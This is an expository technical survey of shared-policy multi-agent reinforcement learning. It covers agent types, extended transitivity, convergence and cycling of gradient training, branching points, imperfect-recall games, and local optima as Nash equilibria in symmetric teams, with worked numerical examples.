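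During an episode, an agent can also learn about the particular rivals it faces. A dealer cannot see how risk-averse its competitors are, but their risk aversion affects how much trade it attracts at a given price, so a dealer whose policy has memory can adjust to them.

The policy reflects only the distribution of types it was trained on, so it can be wrong for a different one. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent decides whether to fight the entrant without knowing whether it is strong. The incumbent loses 1 by fighting a strong entrant, earns 2 by fighting a weak one, and earns 1 by accommodating either. If all firms enter and 60% are strong, the incumbent earns an average of only 0.2 by fighting, so accommodating is better. Fighting becomes better when fewer than a third are strong. An incumbent that trained with 60% strong entrants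 and then met only 20% would keep accommodating and earn 1 instead of the 1.4 it would earn by fighting.

Whether agents know their own supertype can also affect the equilibrium. Suppose seller 1 has a cost of 0 with probability 1/4, seller 2 has a cost of 0 with probability 3/4, and otherwise the cost is 2. Both charge 4 when their cost is 0. When a seller's cost is 2, charging 4 instead of 6 pays only if the rival charges 4 less than half the time. If each seller knows which one it is, seller 1 charges 6 when its cost is 2, because seller 2 charges 4 at least three-quarters of the time. Seller 2 can then charge 4 whatever its cost, because seller 1 charges 4 only a quarter of the time.

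A shared policy that sees only the cost must treat both sellers the same way when their cost is 2. Seller 1 accounts for three quarters of those cases, so its situation carries more weight, and at the shared equilibrium both sellers charge 6. Seller 2 could then gain 1 by charging 4. This outcome is a symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a different game, which assigns the two supertypes to the players at random and in secret. Vadori and colleagues therefore describe V̂ as a symmetrised version of the original game. Their framework also allows a type to include the supertype. With that extra input, the network could tell the sellers apart and reach the equilibrium in which seller 2 always charges 4.

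### Intermediate types and additional agents

Types that lie on a scale have a practical advantage over labels, because experience with some types is informative about others. In an example from Vadori and colleagues, two dealers have risk aversions of 0.5 and 1 in one episode, and their experience helps to train the policy for a dealer with a risk aversion of 0.6 in the next. Separate networks would have to learn nearly the same behaviour twice, and dealers with similar preferences might still end up acting differently.

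Such interpolation is less reliable where the best action changes abruptly. Against a rival that charges 4, a seller with a cost of 0 should charge 4 and one with a cost of 2 should charge 6. The best price switches at a cost of 1, but a network trained only on costs of 0 and 2 could place the switch anywhere in between. A supertype that spreads costs over the whole range would let the network train on the intermediate costs too.

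Supertypes also make it easier to add agents. To expand a simulation from 50 dealers to 500, a researcher can clone more dealers from the same few supertypes without specifying 450 new sets of characteristics. The network's inputs stay the same, whereas one-hot labels would require 450 more. The policy may still need further training, because the equilibrium may shift with more competitors. Using few supertypes also gives researchers fewer numbers to adjust when they calibrate a simulation to data.

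Experiments with simulated robots support giving a policy each agent's capabilities rather than its identifier. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (2024) compares the two approaches on a task in which robots of different kinds transport material. The test teams combined familiar robots in new ways and in new numbers, so every robot could keep its identifier from training. The policies that received capabilities still needed fewer steps to deliver the required amount. The experiments also included robots with capabilities not seen in training, which have no familiar identifier.

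### Which differences a type can describe

Agents can differ in more ways than their goals and costs. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of difference and illustrates four with versions of a game in which two groups of agents move to landmarks. The table's example of the fifth, a difference in policies, comes from the market with two identical sellers.

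| Kind | What differs | Example | Can a type input capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What agents perceive of the same situation | Each group receives its observations in a different order | Largely, since a type can indicate the order, but observations of different sizes also need padding |
| Response transition | How the world affects the agent's own state | Agents have different maximum speeds | Yes, the speed can be part of the type |
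| Effect transition | How the agent affects the rest of the world | One group repels nearby objects and the other attracts them | Yes, though different sets of actions also need padding |
| Objective | The reward | The groups have to reach different landmarks | Yes, the goal can be part of the type |
| Policy | How agents act on the same observation | One of two identical sellers charges 4 and the other charges 6 | Only if the agents' types differ, and otherwise they need a label |

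Policy heterogeneity describes how agents behave, while the other four describe the situation they are in. It can arise without any of the others. Hu and colleagues found that in several StarCraft battles where all the units were of the same kind, the units still divided up roles during training. Hu and colleagues leave out some differences, such as how often agents act, how much computing power they have for learning, and how heavily they discount future rewards. A discount factor would fit naturally into a type, because it is another parameter of the agent's objective.

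By these definitions, agents are heterogeneous if the relevant function differs in even one situation. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) proposes a different test. Two agents have the same type if swapping them, and renaming states, actions and observations where necessary, would not change how any set of policies performs. Agents that differ only in the order of the values in their observations would pass this test, because renaming the observations removes the difference. But a shared network does not do that renaming by itself, and without a label or type it might treat one agent's speed as another's position. Agents that are equivalent in Wang and Lawry's sense may therefore still need an input that tells them apart.

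Wang and Lawry describe a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive a reward equal to the first agent's choice. Their rewards are always identical, but the agents are not interchangeable, because swapping them changes whose choice counts. Even so, a type-blind policy that always chooses 1 is optimal. A type-blind policy loses reward when agents that receive the same inputs would do better to act differently, not merely because their types differ.

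## When training reaches a shared equilibrium, and when it cycles or stalls

Some games have no shared equilibrium, and in others training fails to reach the one that exists. Vadori and colleagues prove that any game with a property they call extended transitivity has a shared equilibrium, and that step-by-step improvement ends at an approximate one. The usefulness of this result depends on how many games have the property.

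### Games with an underlying skill

In chess or tennis, some players are good against almost everyone. Extended transitivity makes this idea precise. It requires a function Φ that assigns each policy a number within a fixed range, which Vadori and colleagues interpret as the policy's skill. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, for all policies π and π′,

$$\hat V(\pi', \pi) - \hat V(\pi, \pi) > \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi) > \delta$$

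If a randomly chosen agent would gain more than ε by switching alone from the shared policy π to π′, then π′ has more skill than π by at least a fixed amount, which can depend on ε but not on the two policies.

For example, suppose the sellers with costs of 0 and 2 share a type-blind policy that charges 4 with probability *p*, and a randomly chosen seller switches to probability *q*. Its average gain is (*q* − *p*)(6 − 6*p*), which is positive only if *q* is larger than *p*. The probability of charging 4 can therefore serve as the skill. Since 6 − 6*p* is at most 6, a gain above ε requires raising the probability by more than ε/6, so δ is ε/6.

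Skill in this sense need not benefit anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches from cooperating with probability *p* to probability *q* gains (*p* − *q*)(1 + *p*). Skill here is the probability of defecting, and as it rises, the copies' reward falls from 3 to 1.

The proof that improvement must end starts from any shared policy. Whenever a randomly chosen agent would gain more than ε by switching to another policy, all the agents adopt that policy. Each such step raises skill by more than δ, and skill stays within a fixed range, so the number of steps must be smaller than that range divided by δ. The process stops when no switch gains more than ε, which makes the policy an ε-shared equilibrium. In the market example with ε = 0.6, δ is 0.1 and the range is 1, so there can be at most nine steps.

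An exact equilibrium then exists if there are finitely many observations, actions and types and the rewards are bounded. A policy is a finite list of probabilities in this case, so as ε shrinks to zero, some subsequence of the ε-shared equilibria converges to a limiting policy. Because rewards change continuously with the probabilities, no agent can gain by deviating from that limit.

These steps are more powerful than training updates because each can jump to any policy. Vadori and colleagues (2020) conclude that a run of gradient updates that each gain more than ε also ends at an ε-shared equilibrium. This is true only if the run ends because no better policy exists, rather than because small changes have stopped helping.

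### A bound on the number of updates

Vadori and colleagues closed this gap in 2022 for policies that store a separate probability for each combination of observation, type and action. Their algorithm, projected gradient ascent, moves the stored numbers to the nearest valid probabilities after each gradient step. The table lists the proof's assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
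| The game with payoff V̂ is extended transitive | Every gain in reward then raises the skill |
| Finitely many observations, actions and types, and bounded rewards | V̂ then changes smoothly with a finite list of probabilities |
| One free parameter for each probability | Training can approach any better policy gradually |
| Exact gradients | Every update then raises the reward of an agent that switches alone |
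| A small enough step size α | Larger steps can overshoot |
| Training reaches every situation that a best deviation would lead to | The gradient is zero for situations that never occur |

Suppose that the current policy is not an ε-shared equilibrium. Since every probability can change freely, shifting a little probability towards better actions already helps, so the gradient cannot be close to zero. The next update therefore gains at least *c*ε², where *c* is a constant, and the skill rises by at least φ(*c*ε²). Here φ is a function that gives the smallest rise in skill for a gain of a given size. At least one of the first *N* policies is then an ε-shared equilibrium if

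$$N \ge \frac{\text{range of }\Phi}{\varphi(c\,\varepsilon^2)}, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha\beta)}{8\,(1+2\alpha\beta)^2\, D^2\, S L}$$

*S* is the number of observations, *L* is the number of types, and β measures how sharply the gradient can change. *D* compares how often a situation arises under a best deviation with how often it arises in training. If skill rises in proportion to reward, halving ε quadruples the bound.

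The bound can be very large. With 100 observations, two types, ten actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the step size must be below about one ten-millionth. If skill is in units of reward and spans a range of 10, and ε is 1 (1% of the largest possible total reward), the bound is about 1.6 trillion updates even with the most favourable values of α and *D*. The theorem establishes that this kind of training eventually succeeds, but it doesn't indicate how long a real run takes.

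The result also does not show which of the *N* policies is the approximate equilibrium, and training may later move away from that policy. Since the skill rises at every update, at most *N* updates can start from a policy that is not an ε-shared equilibrium. With a fixed step size, training therefore eventually stays among ε-shared equilibria, but there is no bound on when the last exception occurs. If the game has only one shared equilibrium, training converges to it.

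### Potential games

Extended transitivity is closely related to an older idea in game theory, the potential game. In such a game, a single function *P*, the potential, records what any player gains by changing its own strategy. Players who each pursue their own reward are then all climbing the same hill, as the members of a team with a common reward do. For a symmetric two-player game with payoff *u*, the condition is

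$$u(y,z) - u(x,z) = P(y,z) - P(x,z)$$

for all strategies *x*, *y* and *z*. A generalised ordinal potential game requires only that *P* rises whenever a player gains.

Since agents with a shared policy all change together, the natural measure of skill is *P*(*x*, *x*), the height of the hill when both players use *x*. When both move from *x* to *y*, it changes by

$$P(y,y) - P(x,x) = \big[u(y,x) - u(x,x)\big] + \big[u(y,y) - u(x,y)\big]$$

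This is the gain of a player who switches first plus the gain of the other player who follows. Vadori and colleagues show that a generalised ordinal potential game with a symmetric potential has extended transitivity if following always pays whenever switching first does. (They leave aside the technical requirement that a single δ must work for all policies.)

The market with two sellers who both have a cost of 2 is a potential game, but it does not have extended transitivity. If both charge 6, the first to switch to 4 gains 2, but a seller who follows loses 2. The same is true of switching from 4 to 6. Since each price is a profitable switch from the other, each would need more skill than the other, which is impossible. Gradient training with small steps still succeeds, because its update is proportional to 2 − 4*p*, which moves the shared policy steadily to the equilibrium where each price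 has probability one half. Extended transitivity is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and a game can lack it because of large jumps that gradient training never makes.

### Circling an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. But there is no skill to learn. Switching from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock each beats the previous move, so Φ would have to rise at every switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

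Suppose that a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and that the shared policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ¼ and scissors earn −¼. If the weights are the probabilities, an update with a step size of 0.1 changes them from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0.275 and 0.225, which moves the policy slightly further from the equilibrium.

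Each step moves the policy farther from the equilibrium, because the update points at right angles to the line between the two. Infinitely small steps would trace a circle around the equilibrium, but any larger step ends slightly outside it. In this example, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 1.5% per update. After about 50 updates, the policy temporarily stops playing one of the moves, and from then on it stays at least twice as far from the equilibrium as it began.

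Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain such failures by proving that any symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, every policy has a rating, and the result is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each policy's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Self-play improves a policy's rating, but in the cyclic part, a policy that learns to beat its latest version may not beat earlier ones. They expect cycles especially in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft. In two-player zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as chess, self-play provably can converge to a Nash equilibrium, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview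 of the field.

### Stalling where every deviation pays

Training can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose that two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1. An agent that chooses *x* while the other chooses *y* receives

$$u(x,y) = 2(x-y)^2 - x^2$$

so it benefits from being far from the other agent but pays for being far from 0. A deterministic shared policy, which always picks the same number, has an own-policy gradient of 4(*x* − *y*) − 2*x*. With *y* = *x*, this is −2*x*, which always points towards 0. With a step size of 0.1, a policy that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.64, then to about 0.51, and so on.

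At 0 both agents receive 0, and an agent that moves to *x* alone receives 2*x*² − *x*² = *x*². Any move away from 0 therefore raises its payoff, and moving to 1 or −1 raises it most, to 1. The gradient is zero at 0 because the lone deviator's payoff has its minimum there. No other number is an equilibrium either. If both agents choose 1, for example, one that switches to −1 receives 7 instead of −1.

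The agents can do better if they differ or randomise. A policy that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability earns 3 on average, because the agents match half the time and receive −1 each, and otherwise receive 7 each. This is a shared equilibrium, because a choice of *x* against this policy earns *x*² + 2, which is largest at −1 and 1. A network that learns how much to randomise would not stall, because the update would spread its choices away from 0. If the agents have labels, one can always choose 1 and the other −1, so both receive 7.

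The game has an exact potential, *P*(*x*, *y*) = *x*² + *y*² − 4*xy*, which is highest when one agent is at 1 and the other is at −1. A shared deterministic policy without agent labels can move only along the line *x* = *y*, where the potential is −2*x*² and is highest at *x* = 0. Two separate policies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 would move apart, because each one's gradient points away from the other.

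Evolutionary biologists call such points branching points. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, study populations in which small mutations spread if they do better than the current trait. A trait is convergence-stable if nearby populations evolve towards it, and evolutionarily stable if no nearby mutant can invade once it is established. A branching point is convergence-stable but not evolutionarily stable. The paper's test uses the fitness of a rare mutant *y* in a population of *x*, which here is *u*(*y*, *x*) − *u*(*x*, *x*). At a point where the gradient vanishes, let *b* be the second derivative of this fitness in *y* and *a* its second derivative in *x*. The point is a branching point if *b* > 0 and *a* > *b*. In the example *b* is 2 and *a* is 6, so 0 is a branching point.

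A biological population that reaches an evolutionary branching point splits into two groups with different traits. Mutants with traits outside the range of those two then repeatedly replace the group whose trait lies between the mutant's and the other group's. Agents that share a deterministic policy cannot split, because every update changes them all together.

### Looking for cycles in the reward curve

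Vadori and colleagues propose a practical check for extended transitivity, which is to watch the shared policy's reward during training. They argue that the reward should rise more or less steadily if extended transitivity holds, and go up and down, as in rock-paper-scissors, if it fails. The dealers' reward in their simulated market did rise. The table applies the check to the games above.

| Game | Extended transitivity | Shared reward during training | Where training ends |
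|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Falls from 3 to 1 | At the shared equilibrium |
| Two sellers with a cost of 2, starting at a price of 6 | No | Rises from 12 to 12.25, then falls to 12 | At the shared equilibrium |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | Always 0 | It keeps circling |
| *u*(*x*, *y*) = 2(*x* − *y*)² − *x*² | No | Rises steadily to 0 | At a point that is not an equilibrium |

In any symmetric zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays against itself wins exactly as much as it loses, so its average reward is always zero, whether it is improving or cycling. The Prisoner's Dilemma would fail a check for steadily rising reward although it has extended transitivity, and the game that stalls would pass although it lacks that property. Wide swings in reward would still be a sign of cycling in a general-sum market, but a steady rise is weak evidence that training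 has found an equilibrium.

A more direct test, based on the definition of a shared equilibrium, is to keep all agents but one on the finished policy, train the remaining agent separately, and measure how much more it earns. In the game where training stalls, that agent could gain 1. If it gains nothing, the policy may be an equilibrium, or the extra training may have missed a better response.

### Measuring how much of a game is cyclic

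Vadori and colleagues also measure the structure of a game from the way its players' gradients interact. Suppose two players each have a single weight, θ₁ and θ₂. Let *c*₁₂ be the rate at which player 1's gradient with respect to its own weight changes as θ₂ increases, and let *c*₂₁ be the rate at which player 2's changes as θ₁ increases. If both players receive θ₁θ₂, both numbers are 1, and the players follow the gradient of the same payoff. If player 2 receives −θ₁θ₂ instead, *c*₁₂ is 1 and *c*₂₁ is −1. Player 1 then does better when the weights have the same sign and player 2 does better when they have opposite signs, so the weights circle around zero.

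Any pair of numbers splits into an equal part, (*c*₁₂ + *c*₂₁)/2, and an opposite part, (*c*₁₂ − *c*₂₁)/2. In games between networks, tables of second derivatives take the place of the two numbers and split in the same way, into a symmetric part *S* and an antisymmetric part *A*. Vadori and colleagues leave out the effect of each player's weights on its own gradient, which would otherwise dominate. The tables are too large to store, but it is possible to compute their products with the players' combined gradient *G*. The cyclic share of the game is then

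$$\omega = \frac{\lVert A^{\top} G\rVert}{\lVert A^{\top} G\rVert + \lVert S G\rVert}$$

and the potential share is 1 − ω.

Vadori and colleagues tracked ω during training in their currency market. With one dealer and one client, both seeking profit, ω was about 0.6. After they added an identical second dealer, ω fell to 0.2 between dealer and client and was 0.6 between the two dealers. They interpret this as competition moving to the dealers, to the client's benefit. With a client that wanted to trade fixed amounts at any cost, ω was close to 1, which they attribute to the lack of a common skill.

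The cyclic share describes how separate players affect each other, but it does not show whether a shared policy converges. In the game that stalls, *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₁ are both −4, so the cyclic share is 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is always minus the other's, so *c*₂₁ is −*c*₁₂ and the cyclic share is 1 wherever the two interact. This includes games in which the better player reliably wins and self-play works well, such as those that fit the Elo ratings used in chess.

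### When a shared equilibrium exists at all

Rock-paper-scissors has a symmetric equilibrium even though it lacks extended transitivity. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, as long as they can randomise. The result extends to shared policies if the episode has a limited number of steps, there are finitely many observations, actions and types, and the policy remembers everything its agent has seen and done. With that memory, an agent that randomises at each decision can achieve anything it could by choosing a complete plan at random beforehand. The agents may have different supertypes, because V̂ treats each agent as if it had drawn its place at random.

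An equilibrium may not exist if the policy cannot randomise, as in the game that stalls, or if it has limited memory. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave a finite game that has no equilibrium when a player with limited memory randomises separately at each decision. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, present it as a penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shooter scores only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper guesses the wrong side.

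If the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump that way, and the shooter would do better to switch sides. At an equilibrium, the shooter must therefore be equally likely to shoot either way. But a shooter that tosses a coin at both moments will often pick different sides. While the goalkeeper is still guessing, the shooter could avoid this by always choosing left, and would earn 1 on average instead of 0. The goalkeeper would then jump left, the shooter would switch to the right, and the cycle would continue without end.

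Tossing one coin before the game and following it both times would restore the equilibrium, but the network would have to remember the result. A shared network that plays both roles, with the role as its type, therefore has a shared equilibrium in this game if it has memory but not otherwise. Keeping two memoryless networks, one for each side, and picking between them at random before each kick would also restore the equilibrium.

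*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that a weaker kind of equilibrium always exists. This equilibrium treats each decision point as a separate player who cannot coordinate with the others. Tossing a coin at both moments qualifies, because the shooter gains nothing by changing only one of its choices. The gradient is also zero, so training could stop at that point even though the shooter would do better by changing both choices together.

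It can also be hard to determine whether an equilibrium exists. *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (Bouyer, Markey and Vester, 2014) studies networks of identical devices, such as phones that adjust their transmitting power and only partly observe each other. The paper proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a game has a symmetric equilibrium in deterministic strategies. If the strategies' memory is limited, the problem is solvable, but solving it can require computer memory that grows exponentially with the size of the game. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some single strategy is an equilibrium for every number of players. Researchers who train a policy with 50 agents therefore cannot expect a general method for checking in advance that the equilibrium will still hold with 500.

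### Neural networks and sampled gradients

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes. Vadori and colleagues prove two results for noisy gradients, using policies that still have separate parameters for every situation and a small bonus that keeps all probabilities above zero. In one, the noise multiplies each component of the gradient by a random positive factor that averages 1, and the number of updates is again bounded with certainty. But sampling often gives the gradient the wrong sign, which a positive factor cannot do. In a single episode, for example, Seller B's weight moved by 7 or −6 step sizes when the average was ½, so the factor was 14 or −12.

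The other result allows factors of this kind, but it requires training to discard any update that doesn't sufficiently raise the reward of an agent that switches to the new policy alone. An update passes this check with probability close to 1 if the gradient is spread evenly over many parameters. If one parameter accounts for the whole gradient, the guarantee can disappear. The check also requires the exact expected rewards of the old and new policies, which are not available in real training.

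The simulated currency market departs from these assumptions in several other ways. Dealers set prices on a continuous scale, and the clients learn too, although the proofs treat them as fixed. The shared policy is a neural network trained with PPO. The network uses the same weights in all situations, so an update that improves its behavior in one can worsen it in another, and a better policy may exist even when the gradient is close to zero. The theorems therefore make it plausible that sharing leads to an equilibrium in games with a clear skill component, but they do not prove it for any of the large simulations that use sharing.

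Convergence proofs for exact gradients have been difficult to extend to sampled gradients, even for teams with a common reward. An earlier version of *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) included a proof that training converges with sampled gradients if the bonus for randomness is strong enough. The authors found a mistake in the proof and now claim convergence only for exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps.

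*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses the convergence of policy gradients in games that are close to potential games, but each player has a separate policy rather than a shared one. *NePPO* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns an approximate potential function for a general-sum game and uses it to train the agents. The algorithm found approximate Nash equilibria even in zero-sum games that have no exact potential, but no one has yet proved that its training converges.

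*Kant-Q* (2026) provides a convergence rate for learning from sampled experience in symmetric games, using a table of values for each agent. The agents learn a Kantian equilibrium rather than a shared one. Like the co-action equilibrium, it assumes that everyone adopts the same strategy. The agents learn only from steps on which they all choose the same action. If ten agents with four actions each explore 10% of the time, the chance that they all try a particular action that none of them currently prefers is about one in ten quadrillion. *Kant-Q* therefore gives all agents the same random seed during training, so that they always explore together. Each agent then faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, for which convergence rates were already known.

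## Identical policies in teams that share one payoff

Shared training can stall at a point where one agent would gain by moving far away from the others, as in the game where two agents each pick a number between −1 and 1. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that this cannot happen if all the agents receive the same payoff and can randomise over a finite list of actions. Once no small change to the common strategy helps the team, no agent can help it by changing its own strategy alone, even by a large amount. The team may still do much worse than it would if its agents took different roles.

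### Two taxis

Emmons and colleagues use an example with two identical self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. If the taxis serve different groups, both receive 2. If they choose the same group, the other is stranded and both receive 1. When each taxi chooses work with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

$$1 + 2p(1-p)$$

which is highest at *p* = ½, where it is 1.5. While Mobile tosses a coin, Auto duplicates its trip half the time whatever Auto does, so Auto cannot improve on 1.5 alone, and neither can Mobile. With divided roles they would receive 2.

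The result depends on the taxis being interchangeable. Suppose Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. The payoff is then 2 if each goes where its permit is valid, 1 if both go to the same place, and 0 if each goes to the wrong place. If Auto chooses work with probability *p* and Mobile with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 1 + *p* − *q*. A type-blind policy makes *p* and *q* equal, so its expected payoff is always 1, and the two own-policy gradients, +1 and −1, cancel. Yet at least one taxi could always raise the payoff by changing its policy alone. If the network receives the permit as the taxi's type, it can send Auto to work and Mobile home and earn 2.

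The converse of the theorem is false, because some symmetric equilibria are not local optima. Suppose both groups are so large that each needs two taxis, so the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, since neither taxi can do better by changing alone, but it earns 0.5, less than any other shared policy. Any small shift in the shared policy towards one destination raises the payoff, so training moves away from this equilibrium.

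### Why a local optimum is an equilibrium

Suppose *n* interchangeable agents use the same strategy, and any one of them could raise the team's payoff by *g* if it alone switched to some action. Now let every agent switch to that action with a tiny probability *p* and otherwise behave as before.

Usually nobody switches. With probability about *np*, exactly one agent switches, and the team gains *g* whichever agent it is, because the agents are interchangeable. Two or more agents switch with probability at most *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2. Their clash might greatly lower the team's payoff, but as *p* shrinks, clashes become rare much faster than single switches do.

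For example, suppose that ten agents each switch with probability 0.0001, that a lone switch gains 1, and that a clash loses 1,000. Single switches add about 0.0010 to the expected payoff, and clashes subtract at most 0.00045. This small change, made by all the agents, therefore raises the team's expected payoff, so their original strategy was not a local optimum.

The own-policy gradient leads to the same conclusion. In a common-payoff game, the gradient when all copies move together is *n* times the own-policy gradient, so one is zero exactly when the other is. The expected payoff is also linear in one agent's action probabilities when the other agents' policies are fixed, so if no small change by that agent helps, no large one does. This argument applies wherever gradient ascent could stop, including the worst policy in the game with two large groups. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The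 Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, use this equivalence for two players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, extend it to any number of players and to games in which the players match up only after some actions are renamed. Emmons and colleagues had conjectured that their own result extends to such games.

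After shared training has reached a local optimum, the team can therefore improve only if at least two agents change. The direct test for a shared equilibrium trains one agent separately while the others keep the finished policy. In the taxi game, this test would show no improvement, although the payoff is a quarter below the best possible.

Requiring identical strategies also makes the search harder. Without that requirement, the best outcome is the largest entry in the team's payoff table. Ghosh and Hollender prove that, even with two players, finding an exact symmetric equilibrium is as hard as the general problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops. Gradient descent does find approximate equilibria efficiently, and Tewolde and colleagues conclude that it is about the best general method available.

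### Agents that do not yet know their type

Agents with different abilities or needs can still be interchangeable if they all draw their types from the same supertype and each one's policy is fixed before it learns its type. Emmons and colleagues call this the "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. A shared policy that takes the type as input can be chosen this way, and the theorem applies to that choice.

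In their example, two robots want a resource that only one can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with a high need and 4 to a robot with a low need, and each robot's need is high with probability ½. Each robot sees only its own need and acts either cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The team's payoff is the resource's value to the robot that gets it.

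A robot with a low need should always be cautious. If a robot with a high need is aggressive with probability *p*, the team expects

$$5 + \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{3}{2}p^2$$

because aggression helps against a robot with a low need but risks a clash with another that has a high need. The best value of *p* is 1/6, which earns about 5.04. (The paper prints 4.28, but this is an arithmetic slip, since two robots that are always cautious already earn 5.) Giving the robots different roles, so that one is aggressive whenever its need is high and the other is always cautious, earns 5.25. Letting each robot see the other's need would be worth more than that. A single shared policy could then reach 5.5, because only a robot with a high need that faces one with a low need would be aggressive.

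The theorem also covers teams in which only some agents are interchangeable, and the payoff can depend on which agents share a policy. In another example, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each next to a group of guests, and each holds either food or drink. Guests can reach the butler at their own corner and the two next to it. A group's payoff is 2 if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if no drink. If all four butlers use one policy, their best policy is to hold drink with probability about 0.59, for an expected payoff of about 1.66 per group. If each pair of opposite butlers has its own policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group receives 2.

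### How far the guarantee extends

Real agents rarely have exactly equal payoffs or reach an exact optimum, but Emmons and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually. If each agent's payoff differs from the common one by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating. For example, if the taxis' payoffs were off by up to 0.05, neither could gain more than 0.1. If the agents' strategies are within a total variation distance δ of a local optimum, no agent can gain more than 4δ times the largest payoff. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two sets of strategies give to any event.

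The result extends to several competing teams, such as two taxi companies. If each company's shared policy is a local optimum given the other companies' policies, no individual taxi in any company can gain by deviating.

The paper names several limits, two of which matter for trained networks. One is that the proof assumes an agent can move a tiny amount of probability onto any single action. A network that draws a number from a bell curve cannot do this, because it can only shift or stretch the whole curve. Suppose both agents in the game that stalls received its potential as a common payoff. If they shared a policy that always picks one number, 0 would be a local optimum, but one agent could raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by moving to 1 alone.

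The other limit is that the theorem treats a complete plan for a multi-step episode as a single action, whereas a network adjusts its probabilities at each step. Suppose a single agent moves left or right twice and receives 1 for going left both times, 2 for going right both times, and nothing otherwise. If it always goes left, including after a first move to the right, no small change to its step-by-step probabilities helps, because a rare first move to the right would nearly always be followed by a move to the left. Shifting a little probability directly onto the plan "right, then right" would help. Policy gradients avoid this problem if the agent keeps trying both moves at both steps, since it then learns that after a first move to the right, going right again is better.

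### Small changes by several agents at once

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no agent can gain by deviating alone. In the taxi game, if Auto chooses work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52, and it keeps rising as the two probabilities move further apart. Neither change helps without the other, but once Auto is more likely to work than go home, Mobile strictly prefers to go home.

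Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, a local optimum among identical strategies remains a local optimum when agents can make small, different changes if and only if the strategy is deterministic. If the agents randomise, some group of them could always do better by coordinating. If they do not randomise, nearly every agent that deviates alone lowers the shared payoff. That loss is proportional to the probability of deviating, whereas a joint deviation raises the payoff only when several agents deviate at once, which is much rarer.

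A game is degenerate when ties undermine this reasoning. In one example, two players each receive 1 whenever either plays *a*, slightly more than 1 if one plays *b* and the other *c*, and −10 if both play *b* or both play *c*. The best identical strategy is deterministic, with both always playing *a*, but either player could switch without loss while the other plays *a*. If one shifts a little probability to *b* and the other shifts a little to *c*, their shared payoff rises.

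A stable shared policy can be worse than one with divided roles. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots receive 1 if all of them play *a*, slightly more, say 1.1, if exactly one plays *b* and the other nine play *c*, and nothing otherwise. Identical robots that aim for the larger reward do best by playing *b* one time in ten and *c* the rest of the time, which succeeds 39% of the time and earns about 0.43 on average. They earn more by all playing *a*, and small joint changes from there reduce their reward.

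Emmons and colleagues measured how often the best identical strategy randomises in games generated by GAMUT, a program that produces test games. They drew 100 games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions per player. They ran 20 searches on each game, half with a standard optimiser and half with a simulation of evolving populations, and took the best result as the best strategy. In games with payoffs drawn uniformly at random, the best identical strategy randomised, and so was unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the setting. In coordination games, where all players must choose the same action to do well, it never randomised.

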